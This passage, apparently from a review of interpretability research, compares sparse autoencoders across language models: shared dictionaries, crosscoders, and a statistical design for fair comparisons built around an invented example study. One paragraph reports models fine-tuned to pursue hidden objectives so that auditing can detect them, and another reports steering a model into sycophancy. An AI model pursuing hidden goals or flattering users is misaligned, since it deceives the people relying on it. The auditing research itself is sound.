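Causal effects carry over less reliably. FADE's scores for clarity, responsiveness and purity correlated at about 0.9 between models, but its faithfulness score, which tests a latent's effect on the output, correlated at only 0.37 to 0.46. Ognev and colleagues also amplified the same latent in each model and listed the 30 tokens it promoted most. The median overlap between two models was 0.19, compared with zero for mismatched latents. Token overlap somewhat understates the agreement, since a latent for geology promoted English words in Gemma and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen. When they steered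 the models with 12 shared latents, those for geological layers and for text in capitals worked in all four models, and those for religion, war reporting and nutrition worked in three. The latent that detects month names did not make any of the models write about months.

A shared dictionary can also translate a direction found by other means. Jiralerspong and Bricken started with a direction that makes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct sycophantic. They found the shared latents whose Llama directions were most similar to it, then averaged those latents' directions in Qwen3-8B, weighted by similarity. Steering Qwen with this average made it sycophantic in much the same way. No single latent closely matched the original direction (the highest cosine similarity was 0.38), so the translation depended on several latents.

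### Attaching a new model

Descriptions are reusable only if a new model can be added to the dictionary without changing it. Ognev and colleagues trained SharedSAE on three models, froze it, and trained an encoder and decoder for the fourth. On average, the new model reached 97.9% of the explained variance of a separate SAE with the same amount of training. That figure alone is weak evidence that the latents kept their meanings, because an encoder and decoder together are an ordinary SAE and could have given them new ones. The correlation between the new model's activity and the original models' is better evidence. It was 0.785, the same as when SharedSAE was trained on all four models together.

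Another trial shows why the new model has to choose latents alone during the test. Qwen3.5-2B uses a faster form of attention in three-quarters of its layers, unlike any of the original models. The researchers attached it twice, once with only the original models choosing latents during training and once with Qwen3.5 choosing alone half of the time. Both versions worked well when the models chose latents jointly. When Qwen3.5 chose alone in the test, the version trained only on the original models' choices explained 35% of the variance, compared with 78% for the other.

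Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, use a method that takes less compute. They train a dictionary of features on a panel of four models, freeze it, and fit only a linear decoder for the new model. The atlas then predicts the new model's activations from the features active in the panel models. A second SAE decomposes what this prediction misses.

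To test whether this reveals unusual behaviour, Wu and Che fine-tuned new models to pursue hidden objectives, such as promoting an invented dessert brand. The second SAE's top-ranked latent matched the planted objective in all six runs. On Mistral, the best matching latent ranked 12th in an ordinary SAE and 9th in a crosscoder. The method is promising for finding behaviour that the panel lacks, but the objectives were artificial and it was compared with other methods on only one model family.

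How much the atlas misses is harder to interpret. Replacing Qwen2.5-7B's activations with the atlas's reconstruction gives a KL divergence of about 0.18 when Qwen is in the panel and 1.25 when it is left out. Wu and Che attribute the increase to structure that the panel doesn't cover, but any model should do worse when left out, because it no longer contributes to the code. Qwen stands out only in the damage to its predictions, since its unexplained variance rose from 53% to 73% when it was left out, slightly less than the rise for Mistral, from 35% to 59%.

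Ognev and colleagues tried the decoder-only method on their own dictionary. With Gemma as the new model, it reached 80% of a separate SAE's explained variance, and giving Gemma its own encoder raised this to 98%. Much of what an atlas misses may therefore involve features that already have latents in the dictionary but whose activity in the new model can't be predicted from the other models.

### Looking for differences between models

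Researchers also use crosscoders to find features that one model has and another lacks. Each latent has a direction in both models, and the relative lengths of the two show which model it serves:

Share of model A = ‖d_A‖ ÷ (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖)

If a latent's lengths are 3 for model A and 1 for the other model, A's share is 0.75. If the latent serves only A, the share is 1. Training seldom produces such latents, because a latent that serves both models reduces the error for both. In Jiralerspong and Bricken's synthetic data, every kind of crosscoder learned the shared features before those planted in only one model.

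To counter this, the researchers reserved 5% of the latents for each model and prevented the other model's decoder from using them. In synthetic data, this method usually found more of the features planted in one model, but also produced more false positives. Applied to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, it found a Qwen latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and a Llama latent for American exceptionalism. Steering with each latent changed its own model's answers on the topic, but had almost no effect when the latent was translated into the other model. In a second pair of models, the method found a latent in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds, a difference the researchers had not known about.

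Most of the reserved latents did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Training can fill the reserved space whether or not the models differ that much, so finding a latent there is only a reason to investigate it. The results also varied between training runs, with the Communist Party latent appearing for all three seeds but the American exceptionalism latent for only two. Jiralerspong and Bricken add that a latent exclusive to Qwen doesn't mean Llama lacks the concept, because Llama may represent it in a form that a linear map can't translate.

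### Is a shared dictionary a fair measuring instrument?

A shared dictionary gives every model the same latents, but comparisons based on it may be unfair. Thasarathan and colleagues point out that shared training favours concepts that all the models represent well, because these reduce the total error most. A model with many features of its own could therefore score badly because of which other models were included.

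The results for SharedSAE suggest that this matters. The table compares each model's scores with its own SAE and with SharedSAE under solo choices.

| Model | Explained variance, own → shared | KL divergence, own → shared |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.838 → 0.804 | 0.186 → 0.309 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.807 → 0.794 | 0.399 → 0.438 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.812 → 0.795 | 0.262 → 0.279 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.868 → 0.821 | 0.246 → 0.293 |

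Using SharedSAE instead of separate SAEs cuts Gemma's lead over Llama in explained variance from 0.061 to 0.027. SharedSAE's scores varied by at most 0.003 across three seeds, so training noise doesn't explain the change. Sharing also moves Qwen from first to third by KL divergence, so anyone who used only SharedSAE would conclude that OLMo's predictions are preserved best, not Qwen's. Qwen may have more features that the other models lack, or the shared training procedure may suit it less well.

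Evidence from vision models is more extreme. Thasarathan and colleagues' USAE reconstructed DINOv2's activations better than those of SigLIP or an ordinary vision transformer. In Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues' comparison, a USAE trained on a DINO model and the two halves of CLIP explained 51% and 62% of the variance for CLIP but only 11% for DINO. The data and training also differed, so the contrast may not be due entirely to which other models shared the dictionary. Still, a low score in a shared dictionary clearly doesn't necessarily mean that a model is hard to decompose.

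Shared training doesn't remove all the differences between models. Thasarathan and colleagues measured how evenly the three models used each latent, on a scale where 1 means equal use by all three and 0.63 means equal use by two. More than 1,000 of the 6,144 latents were at the top of the scale, and a second group was near 0.6. A few were active almost only in DINOv2, including some that responded to lines converging in perspective.

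They also compared the USAE's directions with those of SAEs trained on each model separately. Only 23–38% had a close match (a cosine similarity above 0.5). They take this as a sign that shared training finds concepts that separate training may miss. But SAEs trained on the same model from different seeds also differ in many of their latents. Comparing two such SAEs for each vision model would show how much of the mismatch is due to shared training.

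In SharedSAE, Ognev and colleagues found only 24 latents that respond in a single model, 21 of them in Gemma. The models may have almost everything in common, or the dictionary may have left out most of what they don't share. A synthetic test could show which explanation is right. Ognev and colleagues planted 512 features in three artificial models, and the shared dictionary recovered them at least as well as separate SAEs did. But the test seems to have used only features common to all three models. Planting some features in just one model, as Jiralerspong and Bricken did for crosscoders, would show how many of them SharedSAE loses.

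## How should a comparison across models be designed and reported?

Suppose a team wants to know whether type B SAEs capture labelled concepts better than type A SAEs, and whether the answer depends on the language model. It trains both types on three models, at five sparsity levels and with three seeds, for a total of 90 dictionaries (2 × 3 × 5 × 3). The main outcome is accuracy on the 113-dataset probing suite with five latents per probe. That suite was the most reliable test in Chanin's audit and, unlike SAEBench's version of RAVEL, runs on any language model. The team and its results are invented, but published experiments show how much these decisions can matter.

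### What to hold equal

Model P has 16 layers and activations with 1,024 dimensions, Q has 24 layers and 2,048 dimensions, and R has 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions. Any way of matching them gives some models an advantage.

| What to match | The team's choice | What the choice favours |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Halfway through each model | Models that represent the tested concepts most clearly at mid-depth |
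| Dictionary size | 16 latents per dimension | Wide models on reconstruction, narrow models on absorption |
| Sparsity | L0 of 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320 | Narrow models, since 80 latents are a larger share of their width |
| Training | 500 million tokens per SAE | Small dictionaries, which get more tokens per latent |
| Tuning | Eight trial settings per method and model | Methods with few settings to tune |
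| Text | The same documents for every model | Models that learned from similar text |
| Tokenizer | L0 counted per token | Models with short tokens, which get more active latents per page |

Depth can affect scores more than the method does. Korznikov and colleagues trained BatchTopK SAEs at layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. Accuracy with one latent rose from 0.721 at layer 12 to 0.806 at layer 19, while the RAVEL score fell from 0.720 to 0.512. Matching relative depth also assumes that models do similar work at the same fraction of their layers, which may be false. The team therefore repeats the middle sparsity level at three-quarters depth, which requires 18 more dictionaries. If the models rank differently at the two depths, the team reports both rankings.

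With 16 latents per dimension, the dictionaries have 16,384 latents for P, 32,768 for Q and 65,536 for R. If every model's dictionaries had 32,768 latents instead, P would have 32 per dimension and R only 8. Twelve more dictionaries of that size, for P and R at an L0 of 80, show whether this choice affects the result.

Default settings are a poor basis for comparing methods because they lead to very different sparsity levels. In *From States to Dynamics* (2026), eight kinds of SAE on a model trained on Othello games had L0 values from 32.5 to 1,808 at their defaults. With L0 held fixed, their scores for recovering the board from labelled latents still ranged from 0.464 to 0.938. Matching L0 removes only one possible explanation for a gap, since the SAEs also differed in other ways, such as some reading raw activations and others standardised ones.

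The team doubles L0 at each step because the models' widths double. An L0 of 20 in P, 40 in Q and 80 in R is the same 2% of the width, so the team can compare models at equal L0 or at equal L0 per dimension without training anything new. A method that sets sparsity through a penalty may miss its targets. If B reaches L0 values of 60 and 110 instead of 80, with accuracies of 0.80 and 0.83, interpolating on a logarithmic L0 scale gives an accuracy of 0.814 at 80. The report should include the L0 values that B reached.

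Training on equal numbers of tokens does not equalize compute, because compute per token is roughly proportional to width times dictionary size. R's SAEs need 16 times as much per token as P's. For equal compute, P's SAEs would get 500 million tokens, Q's 125 million and R's 31 million. Saving checkpoints at those points allows comparisons at both equal tokens and equal compute, although the equal-compute comparison puts Q and R at a slight disadvantage. SAE training usually ends with a falling learning rate (Karvonen and colleagues lower it to zero over the last fifth), so a checkpoint from the middle of a run is a little worse than a finished run of the same length.

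Extra tuning can make a method look better through luck alone. If eight settings are equally good and their scores differ only by noise with a standard deviation of s, the best of the eight will score 1.42s above the average, compared with 0.56s for the best of two. Giving each method the same number of trials removes this advantage, and rerunning the chosen settings with new seeds removes the inflation from their scores. The trials can be short, since Karvonen and colleagues found that many scores reach most of their final level by 50 million tokens. Karvonen and colleagues also rescale activations to a standard size before training, which helps settings carry over from one model to another.

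The tokenizer affects any score averaged over tokens. Suppose an SAE for model P causes a KL divergence of 0.30 per token and one for model Q causes 0.27, but P's tokens average 4.5 characters and Q's average 3.6. Q's SAE has the lower divergence per token, but P's has the lower divergence per character, at 0.067 against 0.075. The team reports both the per-token and per-character scores, and excludes the same kinds of special tokens in every model.

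### Putting scores on a per-model scale

Raw accuracy depends on how easy a concept is to detect in each model, with or without a good dictionary. One way to adjust for this is to measure where a score falls between a floor and a ceiling:

Share of range = (score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score of a null baseline at the same L0. The ceiling is the accuracy of a probe trained on the full activations for the same examples. The table gives the team's results for method A at an L0 of 80. Each accuracy has a standard error of 0.01.

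| Model | Floor | Ceiling | Method A | Share of range | Standard error of share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 50% | 6 points |
| Q | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 27% | 8 points |
| R | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 55% | 6 points |

A has higher raw accuracy on Q than on P. But it covers half of the available range on P and only about a quarter on Q, so the per-model scale reverses the order. P and R are practically tied on that scale, although they are five points apart in raw accuracy.

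If the score, floor and ceiling all have a standard error of σ, then

Standard error of share ≈ (σ ÷ range) × √(1 + (1 − share)² + share²)

The 23-point gap between P and Q has a standard error of about 10 points, which with only three seeds is suggestive but not conclusive. On a task with a floor of 0.88 and a ceiling of 0.91, a score of 0.89 would be 33% of the range with a standard error of 42 points, too noisy to be useful. A reasonable rule is to report the share of the range only when the range is at least ten times σ, which keeps the share's standard error to about 12 to 14 points. Below that, it is better to report the raw score, floor and ceiling. The team also averages accuracy over the datasets before dividing, because a few datasets with almost no range could otherwise dominate the result.

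The choice of floor can matter as much as the SAE. Chanin ran RAVEL on a Gemma-2-2B SAE with random weights, matched for L0, and it scored 0.29, compared with 0.70 for the original. If 0.29 is the floor and the supervised method's 0.87 is the ceiling, the original covers 70% of the range. The share drops to 45% if the floor is instead the 0.55 that Korznikov and colleagues measured for a frozen decoder, whose latents keep random directions. These figures are only illustrative because the baselines come from different dictionaries on the same model. Still, a team that picks its floor after seeing the results could pick the more flattering one.

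A baseline can also fail to train. Korznikov and colleagues recommend drawing a frozen decoder's directions from the covariance of real activations. For their JumpReLU SAE on Llama-3-8B, this gave an explained variance of zero and a five-latent probing accuracy of 0.500, which is chance level. With uniformly random directions, the same baseline reached an accuracy of 0.771. The trained SAE scored 0.882, so with a ceiling of 0.95 it would cover 85% of the range above the failed baseline but 62% of the range above the working one. The team therefore checks that each baseline reconstructs something before using it, and gives A and B the same floor within each model, because otherwise a method could win by having a worse baseline.

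Their results for BatchTopK SAEs show how subtracting a floor can change the order of real models. With five latents, the trained SAE scored 0.900 on layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and 0.874 on Llama-3-8B. The frozen decoders, which serve as the floor, scored 0.818 and 0.771, so training added 0.082 on Gemma and 0.103 on Llama. The gains differ by about one standard error, too little to say which model benefits more.

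A probe on a few latents can beat one on the full activations when the labels are wrong, so the ceiling isn't a strict maximum. If this happens, the team reports a share above 100% instead of capping it.

### Seeds, intervals and interactions

The study has 15 dictionaries for each method on each model, but it does not have 15 independent repetitions. The team wants to know what happens at each sparsity level, so the levels are part of the question. Runs with the same seed may also share starting weights and data order. For the main result, the team averages the five levels within each seed, then subtracts A's average from B's. This gives three differences per model, and the 95% interval is

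Mean difference ± 4.30 × s ÷ √3

where s is the standard deviation of the three differences (0.008 in each model here).

| Model | B − A, by seed | Mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.048, 0.032, 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.020 to 0.060 |
| Q | 0.018, 0.002, 0.010 | 0.010 | −0.010 to 0.030 |
| R | −0.034, −0.018, −0.026 | −0.026 | −0.046 to −0.006 |

B is better on P and worse on R, and the result for Q is unclear. B's average advantage across the three models is 0.008, which describes neither P nor R. Statisticians call this dependence on the model an interaction, and it should be estimated directly. B's advantage is 0.066 greater on P than on R, with a 95% interval of 0.048 to 0.084. Dividing by each model's range would change the size of these differences, but not which method does better on each model.

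For a claim about language models in general, each model counts as one observation, so this study has only three. Treating the means 0.040, 0.010 and −0.026 as a sample gives an interval of −0.074 to 0.090 for the average advantage. Even this interval assumes the team picked the models at random, which nobody does. The results can support claims about P, Q and R, but they give almost no indication of how B would do on other models.

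Testing more latents or datasets shrinks Chanin's smallest reliable difference, but it doesn't add training runs. Comparing runs in pairs doesn't add any either. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* trained five SAEs per setting and measured the fraction of latents each shared with each of the others. This gives 20 ordered pairs, but they aren't independent, because each SAE appears in eight of them. The shared fraction ranged from 6% to 74% across models, layers and ways of handling massive activations, even though L0 was always about 64, so a spread estimated on one model is a poor guide to the spread on another.

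Three seeds is a small number, and the same 90 dictionaries could instead cover three sparsity levels with five seeds each. If runs at different levels vary independently, the intervals would be about a third narrower, because the multiplier falls from 4.30 to 2.78. Dividing by √5 instead of √3 doesn't narrow them further, because averaging each seed's result over three levels instead of five makes it noisier by the same factor. With fewer levels, the curve would be cruder and could miss a point where A and B change places. The extra levels are probably more useful for a new method, and the extra seeds for a close variant of a familiar one.

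The team should choose its main outcome before seeing any results from the 90 dictionaries. If two methods were equally good and 34 independent metrics (the number in Chanin's audit) each had a 5% chance of a false positive, at least one would show a significant difference 83% of the time. Real metrics overlap, so the true figure is lower, but choosing among them after seeing the results is still a problem. The written plan should fix the layer, the number of latents per probe, the floor, the rules for excluding datasets, and the deciding comparison. Pilot runs should use other seeds. The team can still explore the other metrics if it reports all the results and labels them exploratory.

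The results table in *Beyond SAEs* (2026) is a good model for the full report. It covers three dictionary sizes and three sparsity levels on Pythia-160M, and gives the achieved L0, reconstruction, agreement between seeds, and numbers of dead and duplicated latents, with standard deviations. In the smallest dictionaries at an L0 of 32, Matching Pursuit explained 96% of the variance and TopK explained 90%. But 874 of Matching Pursuit's 3,072 latents were duplicates, compared with 15 of TopK's, and its agreement between seeds was 0.51, compared with 0.78 for TopK. A table with only reconstruction and L0 would have made Matching Pursuit look clearly better.

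### Three published checklists

Three groups have published short recommendations for evaluating SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues include a guide for practitioners in the SAEBench paper, Korznikov and colleagues give a minimal protocol for new SAE designs, and van der Ben and colleagues propose a Stability Check and a Minimum Reporting Checklist for automated interpretability scores.

| | SAEBench guide | Minimal protocol | Stability Check and reporting checklist |
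|---|---|---|---|
| Main step | Train SAEs at L0 values from 20 to 200, with directly comparable baselines | Train three frozen baselines with the same data and settings, and score them on the same metrics | Score the same latents several times, changing one part of the procedure |
| Null baselines | No | Yes | No |
| Several training seeds | No | Where feasible | No |
| Repeated draws of test passages | No | No | Yes |
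| Cost per dictionary | 65 to 110 minutes on a consumer graphics card | About 36 hours on an A100, a data-centre chip | About 4,000 to 6,000 language-model calls |

All three hold that a single favourable score isn't enough. Korznikov and colleagues advise reading the gap on each metric separately instead of giving one pass or fail, and SAEBench likewise gives no overall score. Van der Ben and colleagues describe passing their check as a minimum condition for a reliable comparison, not a guarantee that the scores are valid.

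Karvonen and colleagues say that testing several sparsity levels ensures that an improvement isn't statistical noise. It helps, because a lucky run at one level is unlikely to repeat at all the others. But if the levels give mixed results, researchers still need to run multiple seeds. Adding sparsity levels also doesn't fix a test that consistently gives high scores to the wrong thing, though the null baselines partly address this.

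The Stability Check has two thresholds. The first is an intraclass correlation (ICC) of at least 0.5. The ICC measures whether individual latents keep their scores from one condition to another, which is useful for choosing latents but less suitable for comparing methods. If nearly all the latents in a dictionary are equally easy to describe, the ICC will be low even when the average is very stable. The team therefore also gives A and B the same five draws of passages and reports B's average advantage on each draw.

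The second threshold is that the lists of highest-scoring latents from two conditions overlap at least twice as much as expected by chance. This is lenient because, with 250 latents, two random lists of ten share 0.4 latents on average, so lists that share only about 0.8 would pass. Someone who plans to study the top ten should require much more overlap.

The reporting checklist covers the corpus, how passages were selected, the number of draws, the explainer and at least one measure of stability. It leaves out the scorer, though van der Ben and colleagues note earlier findings that a smaller scorer gives lower scores. It also leaves out how the researchers sampled latents and how strongly a latent had to respond to count as active. None of the three sets of recommendations covers how to match subject models, how to set a ceiling, how much tuning each method gets or how people should inspect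 latents.

SAEBench's timings are inconsistent. The text gives 65 minutes per SAE and 107 minutes of preparation, while the table gives 110 and 152. Both gaps are 45 minutes, the time listed for RAVEL, so the text was probably written before that test was added. A study that can't use RAVEL on all its models should allow 65 minutes per SAE, or about 98 hours for 90 dictionaries of 16,000 latents. Larger dictionaries will take longer.

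The frozen baselines take far more time. At about 12 hours per SAE, training the 90 dictionaries takes 1,080 hours, and three baselines for each would add 3,240. The team therefore trains baselines only at an L0 of 80, which reduces them to 54 and their training time to 648 hours. Including the 30 dictionaries for the checks on depth and size, the total training time is about 2,090 hours, and short tuning runs add about 60.

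A team can reduce language-model calls in the same way. Van der Ben and colleagues used five calls per latent and draw, one to write the description and four to score it with different metrics. A team that scores descriptions only with detection needs two calls, so checking the 18 dictionaries at an L0 of 80 would take roughly 36,000 calls instead of 90,000.

### How to report inspected features

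The team also wants people to read some of the latents. It uses a random number generator to pick 100 from each dictionary at an L0 of 80, before anyone looks at them. That gives 300 latents per method and model, and 1,800 in all. If each rater spends about a minute per latent, two raters need 60 hours between them. The three dictionaries per method and model still count as the repetitions, so the team reports a percentage for each dictionary as well as the total.

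Raters should not be able to tell which method or model a latent came from. Hiding the labels may not be enough, because the size of the activations can reveal the model: they are in single digits for Pythia-160M and in the hundreds or thousands for Apertus-8B. The team therefore shows strength as a percentage of each latent's maximum and prints ordinary text without token boundaries. It also mixes in latents from the frozen baselines, and the share of these that raters accept can serve as a floor for each model. Raters write their own explanation before they see an automated one.

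Many latents are excluded before anyone rates them. To find about 250 active latents, van der Ben and colleagues sampled 300 candidates from Pythia-160M's SAE but 2,000 from Apertus-8B's. The average scores therefore represent most of Pythia's dictionary but about an eighth of Apertus's. They also used different activation thresholds, 0.1 for Pythia and 100 for Apertus, to allow for the difference in scale. Requiring ten active passages instead of one would have cut the Apertus sample from 264 latents to 130. A rule based on how often a latent is active in the same documents would be easier to apply equally to both models.

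A report should account for every sampled latent. Suppose that, for method A on model P, 30 of the 300 sampled latents are never active, 60 are active too rarely to judge, and raters can interpret 168 of the remaining 210. That is 80% of the rated latents but 56% of the sample. If all 60 rare latents were interpretable too, the share of the sample would rise to 76%. Reporting the range from 56% to 76% lets readers compare P with a model that has many more rare latents.

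The examples in a figure should also be chosen by a rule. Korznikov and colleagues found clear, abstract concepts among the best of 200 randomly chosen latents even in their frozen baselines, including one for future events and deadlines. A page of the best latents would therefore make a largely random dictionary look convincing. The team ranks each group's rated latents by detection score and prints the best, the worst and the three at the quartiles. For two methods and three models, that makes 30 latents. For each one, the team shows passages from several levels of activation, along with any it found that fit the description but don't activate the latent. The remaining latents go into an online appendix with the raters' explanations and the seed used to select them.
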